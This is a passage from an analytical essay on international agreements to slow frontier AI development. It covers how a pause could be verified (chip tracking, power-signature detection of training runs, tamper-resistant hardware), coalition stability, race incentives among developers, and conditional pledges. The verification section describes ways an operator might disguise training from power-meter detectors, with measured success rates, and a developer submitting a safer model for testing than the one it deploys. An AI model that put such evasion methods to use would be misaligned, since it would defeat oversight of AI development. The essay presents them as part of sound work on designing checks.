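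Gan also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is decisive. In the underlying simulation, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first. Any benefit from a breakout therefore has to come from what the follower can do with a temporary lead. The model also leaves out repeated dealings, which would probably make cooperation easier, and false alarms, which would make it harder.

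### What inspections give away

The cost of monitoring in this model includes only resources. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) treats that cost as negligible and argues that the main obstacle to arms control is what inspectors learn. In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state wants to check that another is not arming. A deal must make arming visible enough to deter cheating without revealing so much else that the inspecting state would rather use the information to attack or build up its own forces.

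Two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspections revealed only whether they were complying, because they could inspect more. But if inspections also expose military weaknesses, there may be no level of access that satisfies both states. Coe and Vaynman use this to explain why Iraq obstructed inspectors even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. Its government believed the United States would use what the inspectors saw to help overthrow it.

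In an AI agreement, an inspector might learn how the leader trains its models. If that knowledge reached the follower, diffusion would speed up and the response window would shrink, so the agreement would need even more inspection. Even if leaks had only a fixed cost, Gan's numbers imply that it could be at most about three quarters of the cost of inspection, because an agreement at the start of the pause fails once the price of monitoring rises from 27 to more than 47.

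Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, are pessimistic about AI for a related reason. They classify 24 weapons technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and by how many other activities depend on the technology. When military uses are hard to distinguish and the technology is widely used, inspectors need deep access and would learn a lot from it. Almost every attempt at arms control in this "dead zone" failed, and they place AI there. They suggest regulating how states behave instead of what they possess, even though other states could then respond only after the damage was done.

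Their argument is strongest for limits on military AI, where inspectors might need access to a system's inner workings to know what it is for. A pause is simpler to check because inspectors need to determine whether chips are training a new model or running an existing one, which they may be able to do without seeing any code.

### What inspectors can check today

Nuclear inspectors and financial auditors check that declarations are correct and complete, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) draws on their methods. For a pause, a declaration is correct if the declared chips are not doing forbidden work, and complete if there are no undeclared chips that could do it.

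#### Finding the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras in data centres immediately. Future chips could also prove roughly where they are by exchanging signals with servers around the world, since the delay depends on the distance. A state that extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location, so this method needs chips that are better protected against tampering.

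It is harder to confirm that no facilities are hidden. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. It found the facilities housing only 15 percent of them, although it looked only for large sites. Satellites reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 high-end chips, but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden facilities to be the first part of enforcement to fail as dangerous AI comes to need less compute.

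New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the specialised memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Tracking chips from the factory could also slow the fall in Gan's catch-up time. If every new chip went to a monitored site, a hidden programme would have only the chips it started with, and its catch-up time would stop falling unless better methods reduced the number of chips needed.

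#### Detecting a training run

During AI training, a data centre's power consumption rises while the chips calculate and falls while they exchange results, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham built a detector that follows this rhythm even when it drifts (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026). An inspector could measure the power by clamping a meter onto an input cable, without relying on the operator's equipment or seeing any code.

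In simulations, the detector found at least 96 percent of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them. Kimpson and colleagues then tested eight ways of hiding training, and only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle succeeded. The strongest version of this method hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but the detector still caught at least 87 percent of such runs within a day. In small-scale training, the method also needed 93 to 267 percent more compute to reach the same result.

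An 87 percent chance of detection within a day is far above the 32 percent that deterrence needs in Gan's example. If it held up in real facilities, a cheat would do better to use undeclared chips. But the results come from simulated power data, and the detector recognises a regular rhythm that other kinds of computing can also produce. At the false-alarm rate Kimpson and colleagues used, an inspector who tested 100 data halls every day would raise a false alarm about once every ten days. A meter reading should therefore lead to an inspection before it leads to a restart.

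Power readings are less useful if an agreement allows some training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tested a similar check on individual chips and found that hidden training, permitted training and work unrelated to AI received nearly identical scores. The check worked only if its reference recordings covered every declared workload. If one was missing, the check either raised constant alarms or could not detect violations. One remedy is to require operators to declare everything they run, which makes any undeclared activity a violation.

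Inspectors can also use compute accounting, in which a data centre logs its work to show that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. Inspectors test the log by rerunning a sample of the work, but Scher and Thiergart note that this requires a data centre that both sides trust with their secrets. Alternatively, operators could limit the connections between small groups of chips, leaving enough capacity to serve customers but too little to train a large model together. Interviews and whistleblower protection need no new technology and can cover many kinds of violation.

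If the parties don't trust any of these methods, they could switch off their chips and let rivals confirm it, which *The Closing Window* (2026) describes as a last resort. This would make checking easy but would stop the chips from serving customers. In Gan's example, raising the cost of pausing from 0.2 to 0.5 would make an agreement impossible from the start, unless monitoring became cheaper.

#### Authentic evaluations and tamper-resistant chips

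An agreement may require tests of models as well as limits on training. A developer could submit a safer model than the one it uses, and an evaluator could steal the model it receives. Some chips already have a protected area that runs only code both parties have approved. Evaluators could use it to confirm that the model they test is identical to the deployed one, without getting a copy. Scher and Thiergart caution that current chips may not withstand attacks by a determined state, and that even an authentic test is limited by the science of evaluation.

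More ambitious proposals, known as flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, add a second processor to each AI chip, in a tamper-resistant enclosure, to report or restrict what the chip does. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Rivals would also have to trust the processor, since its designer could leave a secret way in.

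Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose that each device contain one processor from each of two blocs and lock if the processors disagree. They would also have inspectors examine one finished device in every thousand. If someone had tampered with a batch of 1,000 devices, the inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of noticing. Chips without such devices would still need a register.

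#### How checks slow a cheat

Inspectors can help even if they never catch a breakout, because hiding from them is inefficient. The follower in the earlier example has as much compute as the leader, is six months behind and would catch up in 4.4 months. If monitoring forced it to work on a quarter as many chips, it would need about eight months under Gan's formula, which is longer than the 6.9 months an agreement requires. If it trained on monitored chips with the compute penalty that Kimpson and colleagues measured, it would need between six and eight months. These figures are rough because the penalty comes from small-scale training, but they suggest that a developer could gain time to respond just by making secret training less efficient.

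### Which limits are easiest to check?

Developers can slow down in several ways, and inspectors would have to look for something different for each. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares six rules for pacing a developer. The last column of the table below, taken from *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives the chance of a global catastrophe if the leading country adopts the rule alone while its rival races. That chance is 80 percent with no rule.

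| Rule | What it requires | What a checker must observe | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, with all compute serving customers | No capability or safety research for a year | That no compute trains or improves models | 71% |
| Pause with safety research | Compute moves from capability research to safety research | That capability research has stopped and the safety compute is really used for safety | 29% |
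| Compute floors | Minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research | How the developer classifies its compute, and the safety research it publishes | 41% |
| Safety floor | More compute for safety research, taken from customers | The same as for compute floors | 57% |
| Research-model lag | Capability researchers use only older models | Which model the researchers use | 87% |
| Risk ceiling | The monthly risk of catastrophe stays below a limit | The risk itself, as outside assessors judge it | 97% |

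These figures use specific settings for each rule and assume that the danger ends when one country finishes development. If the rival's development remains dangerous until it finishes too, all six rules leave a risk of 86 to 99 percent, so restraint by one side achieves little.

The full pause is the easiest to check, because inspectors can use power meters and similar tools to look for any training. Adding safety research to the pause reduces the danger much more, but it requires inspectors to tell safety research from capability research. Gan notes that this is harder than telling training from the use of a finished model. Matched safety research, which extends the agreement in the earlier example to month 25.5, has the same problem. Developers could address it by publishing their safety research or by submitting their code to an automated review like the one *Verifying Restrictions on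 Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes, which would look for new algorithms relevant to frontier AI without showing the code to a rival.

A research-model lag is hard to verify because a developer can use a new model internally without releasing it. The lag and the risk ceiling also work poorly against a rival that is racing, because they slow development mainly near the end, when models are most dangerous and the rival can catch up.

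A risk ceiling limits danger directly, whereas the other rules limit it only if safety research works as well as expected. But a ceiling makes the schedule unpredictable. If a ceiling delays development by 12 months when safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, it would delay development by 25 months at half that productivity and by 52 months at a quarter. A party could not tell from its rival's speed whether the rival was complying. The parties would also have to agree on an assessor before they could agree on a ceiling.

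## How many parties have to join?

If an agreement has only two parties, neither can leave without ending it. In a larger group, the others may carry on, and the party that left then benefits from their restraint without restraining itself, which economists call free-riding. Every member has the same incentive to leave, so voluntary agreements tend to shrink.

### The smallest group worth forming

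Suppose that each of n parties can hold back or not. A party that holds back loses c and gives a benefit of b to every party, including itself. If b is less than c, nobody holds back alone, because a party would lose c to gain b. If c is also less than nb, everyone would be better off if they all held back.

Suppose that k of them form a coalition and decide together. If they hold back, each member gets kb − c, so holding back is worthwhile only if k is at least c/b. When the coalition has more members than it needs, one can leave and the rest will still hold back, so the leaver saves c and loses only b. When the coalition is only just large enough, a departure makes holding back no longer worthwhile for the rest, and the leaver loses the benefit of the whole coalition's restraint. Economists call a coalition stable if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. The stable coalition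 here has the smallest whole number of members that is at least c/b. *A simple dynamic climate cooperation model* (Kováč and Schmidt, 2019) uses this result as the starting point for a theory of climate treaties.

With ten parties, b = 1 and c = 2.5, the stable coalition has three members.

| Members holding back | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 |
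| 10 | 7.5 | no outsiders |

A member that left a coalition of four would get 3 instead of 1.5. A member that left a coalition of three would get nothing, because the remaining two would stop holding back once restraint brought each of them 2 and cost each of them 2.5. With three members, the ten parties get 22.5 in total, less than a third of the 75 they would get if all held back. They may also get nothing, because if nobody has joined, one party joining alone would not make restraint worthwhile.

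Each of the ten countries would rather be among the seven outsiders, and the model does not determine which three join. Kováč and Schmidt point out that a country therefore gains nothing from a reputation for cooperation, since the others will expect it to carry the burden. A developer known for its caution may face the same expectation.

Making restraint less burdensome can leave the parties worse off, as *Participation Games and international environmental agreements* (Karp and Simon, 2012) shows with the same kind of example. If c falls from 2.5 to 1.5, two members are enough, and the ten parties' combined net gain falls from 22.5 to 17. If c rises to 7.5, eight have to join, and the combined net gain is 20 out of a possible 25. Large coalitions thus form when there is little to gain from them. *A Theory of International Co-operation* reaches a similar conclusion for a prisoner's dilemma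 with many players. About 200 countries can sustain full cooperation only if the gains are small, and for some problems even three countries cannot sustain it.

### Cartels and climate treaties

This theory, too, began with cartels. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) models an industry in which some firms limit their output to raise the price, and the others sell as much as they like at that price. Firms outside the cartel always earn more than those inside. The paper quotes the economist George Stigler, who wrote in 1950 that someone promoting a merger would get from each firm "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation". AI companies that praise a joint slowdown without offering to go first are in much the same position as those firms.

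A stable cartel exists whenever the number of firms is finite, because a member that leaves also lowers the price. In the paper's worked example, the stable cartel has three firms, no matter how many more are in the industry. If the industry has ten firms, the three members earn about 2 percent more than they would under full competition, and the outsiders about 5 percent more. If all ten joined, each would earn 33 percent more.

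Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, applied this reasoning to treaties that no third party can enforce. He used one model in which countries choose whether to sign, and another in which they interact repeatedly and can renegotiate after a breach. In both, agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource.

Later economists concluded that large treaties could still be stable when there was little to gain. *Stable International Environmental Agreements* (Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis, 2006) shows instead that when signatories move first and there are more than four countries, the only stable agreement has two, three or four members. At that size, the members' welfare is close to the lowest it could be with any number of signatories.

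*On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) works through a simpler version in which each further cut in emissions costs more than the one before. The coalition chooses the cuts that are best for its members together, so each member cuts more when the coalition is larger. In suitable units, a member of a coalition of four gets 4.5 by staying and 6 by leaving, and a member of a coalition of ten gets 40.5 by staying and 72 by leaving. With three members, staying and leaving are both worth 2, so at most three will join, whatever the costs and benefits.

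Real treaties are often much larger than this. Harstad notes that 37 countries took on binding emission cuts under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, and that 195 signed the Paris Agreement of 2015. Much of the later theory tries to explain the difference.

### What could keep a larger group together?

The basic model assumes that when one party stays out, the rest sign anyway. Kováč and Schmidt let the rest suspend the talks and try again in the next period. Suppose all ten parties in the example were expected to join, but only nine do. The nine can sign now and get 6.5 each per period, or wait one period for the tenth and get 7.5 each from then on. They prefer to wait if a payoff next period is worth at least 87 percent of the same payoff now. The party that stayed away gets nothing while they wait, so it does better by joining at once.

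This depends on patience and on members being unable to break an agreement they have signed. It also requires that waiting do no lasting harm, which is doubtful for AI because pausing gets harder the longer developers race.

Parties may also stay because they expect that if they left, others would too. Harstad describes a model in which members can leave but never return, and each considers how many would remain once the departures stopped. A coalition of three is stable, so a coalition of four is not, because one member can leave and the other three will stay. A coalition of five is stable, because if one member left, another would follow, leaving three. The same logic gives stable coalitions of 8, 13 and 20. For AI developers, this could work only if they believed that one departure would set off another.

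Investment can have a similar effect. A country that has already built wind farms can cut emissions cheaply, so in the next negotiation the others will ask it to cut more. Countries that expect to renegotiate soon therefore invest less. Harstad shows that if one country stays out, the rest may sign only a short agreement while they wait for it to return. Investment falls during the wait, which also hurts the country that stayed out. With a discount factor of 0.9, this threat can keep up to 21 countries in the agreement if the costs of investing and of using less energy rise equally fast. If the cost of investing rises twice as fast, it can keep only four. An equivalent for AI would be developers putting off safety research until they had a lasting agreement, although this would discourage a developer from staying out only if it expected to benefit from the research.

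Weaker commitments can attract more members. Harstad measures ambition by the weight that each member's limit gives to the other members' interests. At most three countries join when the weight is 1, but up to nine join when it is one quarter. Each of the nine cuts emissions by as much as each of the three did, because more members benefit from every cut, and each gains seven times as much from the agreement. The broad but shallow agreement is better here, but Harstad adds that this advantage can disappear if few countries matter or if some would join anyway. If only five AI developers mattered, a weight of one half would bring in all of them, and weakening the commitments further would only reduce their restraint.

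The limit of three also depends on how costs rise. Karp and Simon prove that at most three parties join if the cost of each further unit of restraint rises at a steady or increasing rate and benefits are proportional to total restraint. Without the cost assumption, a stable coalition can be any size. A country may cut emissions by moving from coal to gas and then to solar power, so its costs change in steps. If one more member makes the next step worthwhile for the whole coalition, that member gains a lot by joining. An AI agreement might also have steps if some safeguards, such as a shared inspectorate, were worth setting up only with enough members.

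### Three developers in a race

A country that stays out of a climate treaty saves the cost of cutting emissions, while a developer that stays out of an AI safety agreement may also win the market. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three equally capable developers during a "takeoff period". This period begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human experts in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its compute to spend on capability research. A catastrophe caused by any of them ruins all three. If there is no catastrophe, each keeps a business of equal value, and one also wins a prize worth three times as much. A year's head start multiplies a developer's odds of winning against a given rival by 2.5.

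Gan calculates how much a month's delay must reduce cumulative hazard (roughly the probability of catastrophe, for small values) before a developer accepts it. Three developers deciding together would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.25 percent, which just makes up for getting their profits later. A developer deciding alone requires 8.3 percent. It bears only a third of the danger its own speed adds, which raises the requirement to 0.75 percent, and its fear of losing the prize adds another 7.5.

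A common rule, meaning one limit that binds every competing developer alike, removes both of these reasons to hurry.

| | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One adopts the common rule's limit | 0.06% for that developer, 35% for its rivals | 69 months for that developer, about 20 for its rivals | 57% |
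| All three follow the common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule nearly halts development, but it still finishes because the supply of compute keeps growing, so a tiny share of that compute eventually supports a lot of research.

One developer's restraint reduces risk by only 27 percent as much as the common rule does. The proportion is about the same for milder restraint. If one developer cuts its research to 5 percent of its compute, the risk falls to 65 percent, compared with 40 percent if all three do the same. For a cut to 10 percent, the risk falls to 68 percent if one developer makes it and 52 percent if all three do.

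The 75 percent risk is an assumption Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also runs the model with a 25 percent risk, which the common rule reduces to 3.8 percent. In that case, a developer deciding alone requires about 7 times as much safety per month of delay as the three together, compared with 33 times at 75 percent, so the incentive to race is weaker but does not disappear.

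#### How large a coalition would hold?

Gan's payoff formula can also show which coalitions would be stable. In the table below, a developer's payoff is set to 1 when all three race, and any developer outside the common rule is assumed to keep spending half its compute on research.

| Rivals following the common rule | Payoff from following it too | Payoff from racing |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3.3 | 4.7 |
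| One | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Neither | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Each developer gets a higher payoff from racing whatever the others do, so this is a three-player prisoner's dilemma. But suppose members go back to racing once restraint no longer benefits them, as in the example with ten parties. Two developers can then sustain the rule, because if one left, the other would start racing too, and both would get 1.0 instead of 1.1. The third stays out because joining would reduce its payoff from 4.7 to 3.3.

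With two developers in the agreement and one racing outside it, the chance of catastrophe is about 39 percent. If the outsider were free to choose its speed, it would slow down somewhat, because it would already be far ahead. That would reduce the danger but make staying outside even more attractive.

If the first two refuse to hold back without the third, the third joins, because it gets 3.3 by joining and 1.0 by staying out. This is the purpose of a minimum participation clause, under which an agreement takes effect only once enough parties, or the right ones, have joined. But the third may doubt the threat, because carrying it out would leave the first two with 1.0 instead of 1.1, although that loss is small.

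### Does the number of developers matter?

In Gan's model, two developers spend 11 percent of their compute on capability research, and the risk is 53 percent. Three developers spend 50 percent, and the risk is 75 percent. Four or five developers spend all compute not reserved for safety on capability research, and the risk is 81 percent. With each additional developer, there is one more rival to take the prize from, and each developer bears a smaller share of the danger it creates.

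These figures assume that the total risk at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of developers. If each new developer adds its own risk instead, developers may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one developer to five.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find the same tendency when firms divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety. The more firms share the pool, the more of it goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects to lose by building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.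 Such firms should welcome a common rule that would spare them a race none of them wants.

The two models differ on what happens when one developer holds back. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect its rivals to slow down too, provided that its commitment is credible. In Gan's model with three developers, a small act of restraint slows rivals only if the prize is worth more than three times the business that each keeps anyway. With four, the prize has to be worth more than eight times that business, and below that rivals speed up. Restraint by one developer is therefore less likely to slow the others when there are more of them.

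Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that merging firms can reduce risk in some circumstances. A merger also leaves fewer parties to persuade, and each matters more to the agreement. But it concentrates control over a powerful technology, and competition authorities may object. When there are few firms, restricting their resources can backfire, because a firm with more resources may spend some of the extra on safety.

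#### Publishing everything

Developers could also remove the incentive to race without limiting anyone's speed. In Gan's model, if all three developers publish their capability findings at once, none can get ahead, and all share the danger that each one's research adds. They then choose to slow to the pace of the common rule.

A company that publishes its research late keeps a head start for as long as the delay lasts, and one that keeps its research private brings back the reason to hurry. Foreign rivals can also read published findings, which would help them catch up with a paused leader and leave the leader less time to respond. Publishing could therefore make an agreement among the leading developers more stable but an agreement with anyone behind them harder to keep.

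Gan argues that the White House accord of September 2026 will not slow the race because it provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, so each company still gains as much from hurrying.

### Who has to be inside?

An agreement needs a party if the other members would stop holding back without it, or if that party could cause the harm they are trying to prevent. Which parties join therefore usually matters more than how many. VoxEU's *global environmental problems need regional solutions* recommends limiting climate negotiations to the twenty or so largest emitters. Emissions would still fall even if the negotiations produced two or three competing treaties.

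#### The leading developers

A limit on speed probably has to include every developer at the frontier. In Gan's model, if one of three developers stays out of the agreement, the risk of catastrophe is 39 percent and the outsider almost certainly wins the prize. The members would be only slightly better off than in an open race, so a small change in their expectations could end the agreement. Agreements on smaller matters, such as sharing accident reports, can start with whichever developers are willing.

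#### Developers some months behind

A developer well behind the frontier adds less danger at first, but it can catch up while the leaders pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* puts the catch-up time at about a year. The leaders could therefore begin without such a developer, as long as it joined before it caught up.

A party behind the leaders may not want to join on the same terms. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018), in *International Environmental Agreements*, found that differences between countries do not make stable coalitions larger. If two types of country differ strongly, any stable coalition contains only one type. Limiting capability instead of freezing everyone's research might ease this problem, because the limit would not constrain followers until they reached it. They could join early, but they would have more reason to leave once the limit affected them. By then the leaders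 would need something to offer them. Harstad reports that very unequal countries may form a large coalition only if some compensate others for joining, and suggests that access to markets is one of the few rewards available in world politics. Leading developers could perhaps offer access to their models or safety research.

#### Publishers of open-weight models

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download and run it. Other parties can respond to a secret training run by resuming their own development, but nobody can recall a published model. A single publisher outside the agreement can also give many other companies that didn't sign a model as capable as its own.

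How much this matters depends on how far the publisher is behind. If its models are well below the level the agreement treats as dangerous, the leaders can tolerate them. As the gap closes, the leaders need a commitment from the publisher about what it releases more than one about how fast it trains. Gan's result about publication does not remove this problem, because it assumes that every developer publishes its research immediately. Here, a follower releases a finished model while the leaders keep their methods secret.

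#### Companies in other countries

Gan models three developers in one country and leaves out foreign rivals. If those rivals are about a year behind, a common domestic rule may be able to delay development by only 12 months. Gan calculates that the best rule under that limit reduces the risk from 75 to 47 percent, compared with 6 percent without a time limit. The 47 percent may be too low because it excludes the danger from the foreign rivals' systems.

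Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, judges traditional arms control ill-suited to AGI and suggests other arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. One concern from cartel theory is that a cartel's outsiders earn more than its members. But an agreement between governments could have as few as two parties. If the United States and China each imposed a common rule on their own companies, neither government could leave and still count on the other's restraint, since the other would have strong reason to lift its rule. The two governments would still have to find ways to check on each other, and each would have to be able to control its own companies.

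## Do promises of the form "I will if you will" work?

A party that fears being the only one to hold back can make a conditional commitment, a promise that binds only if named others make or keep the same promise. Shops do something similar when they promise to match any competitor's price, as do people who sign a contract that takes effect only when the other side signs.

Suppose A and B have the payoffs from the first section's table. Each can sign a binding pledge to hold back if the other has signed the same pledge, and to advance otherwise. If both sign, each gets 2.5. If only A signs, A advances, as it would have done anyway. A therefore cannot lose by signing, and it gains 1.5 if B signs too. A can sign without any confidence in B, whereas an unprotected party in the assurance game had to be 57 percent sure of the other.

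This pledge depends on what B signs, and a pledge that responds to the other side's pledge always leads to a definite result. A promise that depends on what B does is less reliable, as *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) explains. If A and B each promise to match the other's conduct, they keep their promises whether both hold back or both advance. If two shops each promise to undercut the other by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both promises.

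Anthropic has said it expects to pause if other leading developers verifiably do so, a condition that depends on what those developers do rather than what they promise. If every developer made the same statement, they could all keep racing without breaking their word.

### The commitment folk theorem

Kalai and colleagues prove that for any game with two players and a finite number of options, there is a set of binding conditional pledges that lets the players reach every feasible outcome in which each gets at least what it could guarantee itself alone. In the table, that minimum is 1.0 each. Repeated play can sustain the same range of outcomes, but only among patient players. Conditional pledges work even if the players meet only once, so they could in principle restrain a race that a single system will decide.

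In the proof, each player submits a plan for both of them, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback move. If the two plans match, the players carry them out; otherwise, each makes its fallback move, chosen to leave the other as badly off as possible. Neither player can then gain by submitting a different plan.

The players use the numbers for plans that involve chance. In one of the paper's examples, each player can fight or give way. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing. The players could agree to draw lots over who gives way, and each would get 5 on average. To do this without a referee, they add their two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. The result is random as long as one of them picked at random, so neither can rig the draw.

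The theorem assumes that pledges bind. After both sign, A would still gain 0.7 by advancing, but in the model a device, such as an agent with fixed instructions, chooses A's move. A contract might bind two companies in the same country this way, if antitrust law allowed it. Governments have nothing equivalent, so a conditional pledge protects them from a rival that refuses to agree but not from one that agrees and then cheats. Deterring cheating still takes monitoring and a credible threat to resume the race.

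It also assumes that each player's device can respond to the other's pledge, so pledges cannot be secret. Kalai and colleagues leave open what pledges achieve when they are only partly observable. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the theorem to computer agents that have private information and can pledge to reveal it conditionally. Rivals that worry about what inspectors will learn could try a crude version of this by exchanging information in stages, although a leader would usually have more to reveal than a follower.

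Even when both assumptions hold, the parties may do nothing. A gains nothing by signing if B does not sign, so having no agreement is also an equilibrium. Parties that want an agreement also have to choose the same one from many possible texts. Kalai and colleagues think ordinary conversation would usually be enough to settle on one. That seems plausible for a house sale, but it may be harder for developers who disagree about what counts as a pause.

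### Giving up options in turn

Rivals can bind themselves in stages instead of signing one complete agreement. In Deng and Conitzer's *Disarmament Games* (2017), two players take turns permanently giving up options. When one declines to give up more, they play the game with the options that remain. This makes it possible to search systematically for a sequence of promises that leads to a good outcome.

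Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma with a third, painful option.

| | B cooperates | B defects | B picks the painful option |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0.1, 0 |
| **A defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| **A picks the painful option** | 0, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

At the start, both defect and each gets 1. Suppose A gives up the option to defect. If B keeps that option and defects, A's best reply is the painful option, and each gets 0.5. B does better by giving up the option to defect as well, because cooperation is then the best choice for both and each gets 3. The painful option makes it safe for A to go first. Without it, B would keep the option to defect and get 4 while A got nothing, so A would never go first.

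In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the players can still disarm by gradually lowering a cap on the probability that each defects, as long as neither knows which step will be the last. If the process has a one-in-three chance of ending at random after each step, the players will keep going as long as no step cuts a player's cap by more than half. A bigger cut exposes the player who makes it to too much risk. The payoffs here change in proportion to the probabilities, so a cap on the share of its resources that a party devotes to advancing would work the same way if payoffs also changed in proportion to that share.

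Deng and Conitzer prove that, when players can remove only whole options, deciding whether a given outcome is reachable is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as the game grows. This matters little for two developers with a few options each, since a computer could check every sequence, but it matters more if the parties have many options. In *Disarmament Games with Resources*, Deng and Conitzer (2018) found the same difficulty when players give up resources, which removes every option that needs them. Giving up chips would be an example.

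For AI developers, checking whether others have kept their promises is a bigger problem than computation. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies disarmament that others can verify after the fact. Observing an act once proves that a party broke a promise never to do it, but not that it broke a promise to do it only rarely.

### Making every member indispensable

With more than two parties, the usual conditional promise is a minimum participation clause. In the previous section's example, a party that holds back loses 2.5 and gives 1 to everyone, and only three of the ten parties join the agreement. Suppose the agreement now takes effect only if at least m parties join.

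| Minimum number of members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | All ten together get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 22.5 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 6 | 45 |
| 9 | 6.5 | 9 | 67.5 |
| 10 | 7.5 | no outsiders | 75 |

If an agreement has exactly the m members it needs to take effect, each member is pivotal, because leaving would cancel the agreement and that member would get nothing. Outsiders have no reason to join, since the agreement is already in force, so membership tends not to grow beyond m.

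If the parties voted on the minimum before knowing who would be left out, each would do best by voting for ten. But if all ten must join, a single failure keeps the agreement from taking effect. Suppose a party that intends to join fails to do so 5 percent of the time, because its government falls or its legislature refuses to ratify. All ten then join only 60 percent of the time, but at least nine join 91 percent of the time. On average, a minimum of nine is worth 6.6 to each party, compared with 4.5 for a minimum of ten. A minimum of eight would be too low, because the other nine would reach it so often without a given party that the party would do better by staying out.

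These calculations assume that the others would abandon the agreement. Suppose nine have joined and the tenth refuses. The nine can abandon the agreement and get nothing, or drop the clause and get 6.5 each. If the tenth expects them to drop it, it stays out and gets 9 instead of 7.5. Another member can then reason the same way, and so on until the agreement shrinks to the stable three, who really would stop if one of them left.

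A conditional promise therefore has two parts, to hold back if the others do and to stop holding back if they don't. Two rivals in a prisoner's dilemma will willingly carry out the second part, because advancing is the better reply to a rival that advances. In a larger group, the second part is harder to believe than the first. The parties could make it more credible by suspending the talks instead of ending them, as Kováč and Schmidt propose, or by making any change to the clause require a new treaty.

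Matching promises avoid this all-or-nothing threat. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* finds that countries can cut emissions further, and be better off, if they promise to match part of one another's cuts. In the ten-party example, suppose parties can hold back by degrees, and nine of them each promise to add a sixth of a unit of restraint for every unit the tenth provides. Each unit from the tenth then leads to 2.5 units in total, which is just enough to offset what it loses by holding back, so a slightly higher matching rate makes restraint worthwhile. AI developers could use such promises for things they can provide in varying amounts, such as compute for safety research, but each would rather leave the matching to the others.

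### What people do in experiments

#### Promises with a number attached

Reischmann (2015), in *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, put 195 people into groups of five for 20 rounds. In each round, everyone had ten points to keep or put into a group project, and each contribution gave each of the five members six points. Everyone got 30 points if all five contributed and ten if nobody did, but each person always did better by keeping their points.

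In some groups, each member chose whether to contribute. In the others, each member named the number of other contributors they required, from zero to four, or refused to contribute. A computer then found the largest set of contributors whose conditions were all met. If three people each required two others, one required four and one refused, the first three contributed. Picking the largest set resolved the ambiguity that arises when everyone promises to match everyone else.

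In the last ten rounds, members of the conditional groups contributed 93 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent in the other groups. In a second version, people had a 20 percent chance of getting nothing from the project and did not know who else got nothing. Among those who did benefit, the figures were 81 and 53 percent. Cooperation in the conditional groups broke down at the end, partly because some members tried to free-ride.

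In the conditional groups, too, it was an equilibrium for nobody to contribute, but the groups generally moved away from it. A person who requires all four others to contribute risks nothing, because they contribute only if everyone does. *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) proves that if people adjust their promises over time using only such risk-free conditions, every stable outcome is efficient, meaning that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. In *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods* (Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos, 2019), people could also choose how much to give and what total they required. When people knew one another's payoffs, almost 80 percent of outcomes were efficient.

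The computer carried out every promise in these experiments, so they show that people can find good agreements when promises are binding, but not whether people keep promises they could break.

#### Requiring everyone to join

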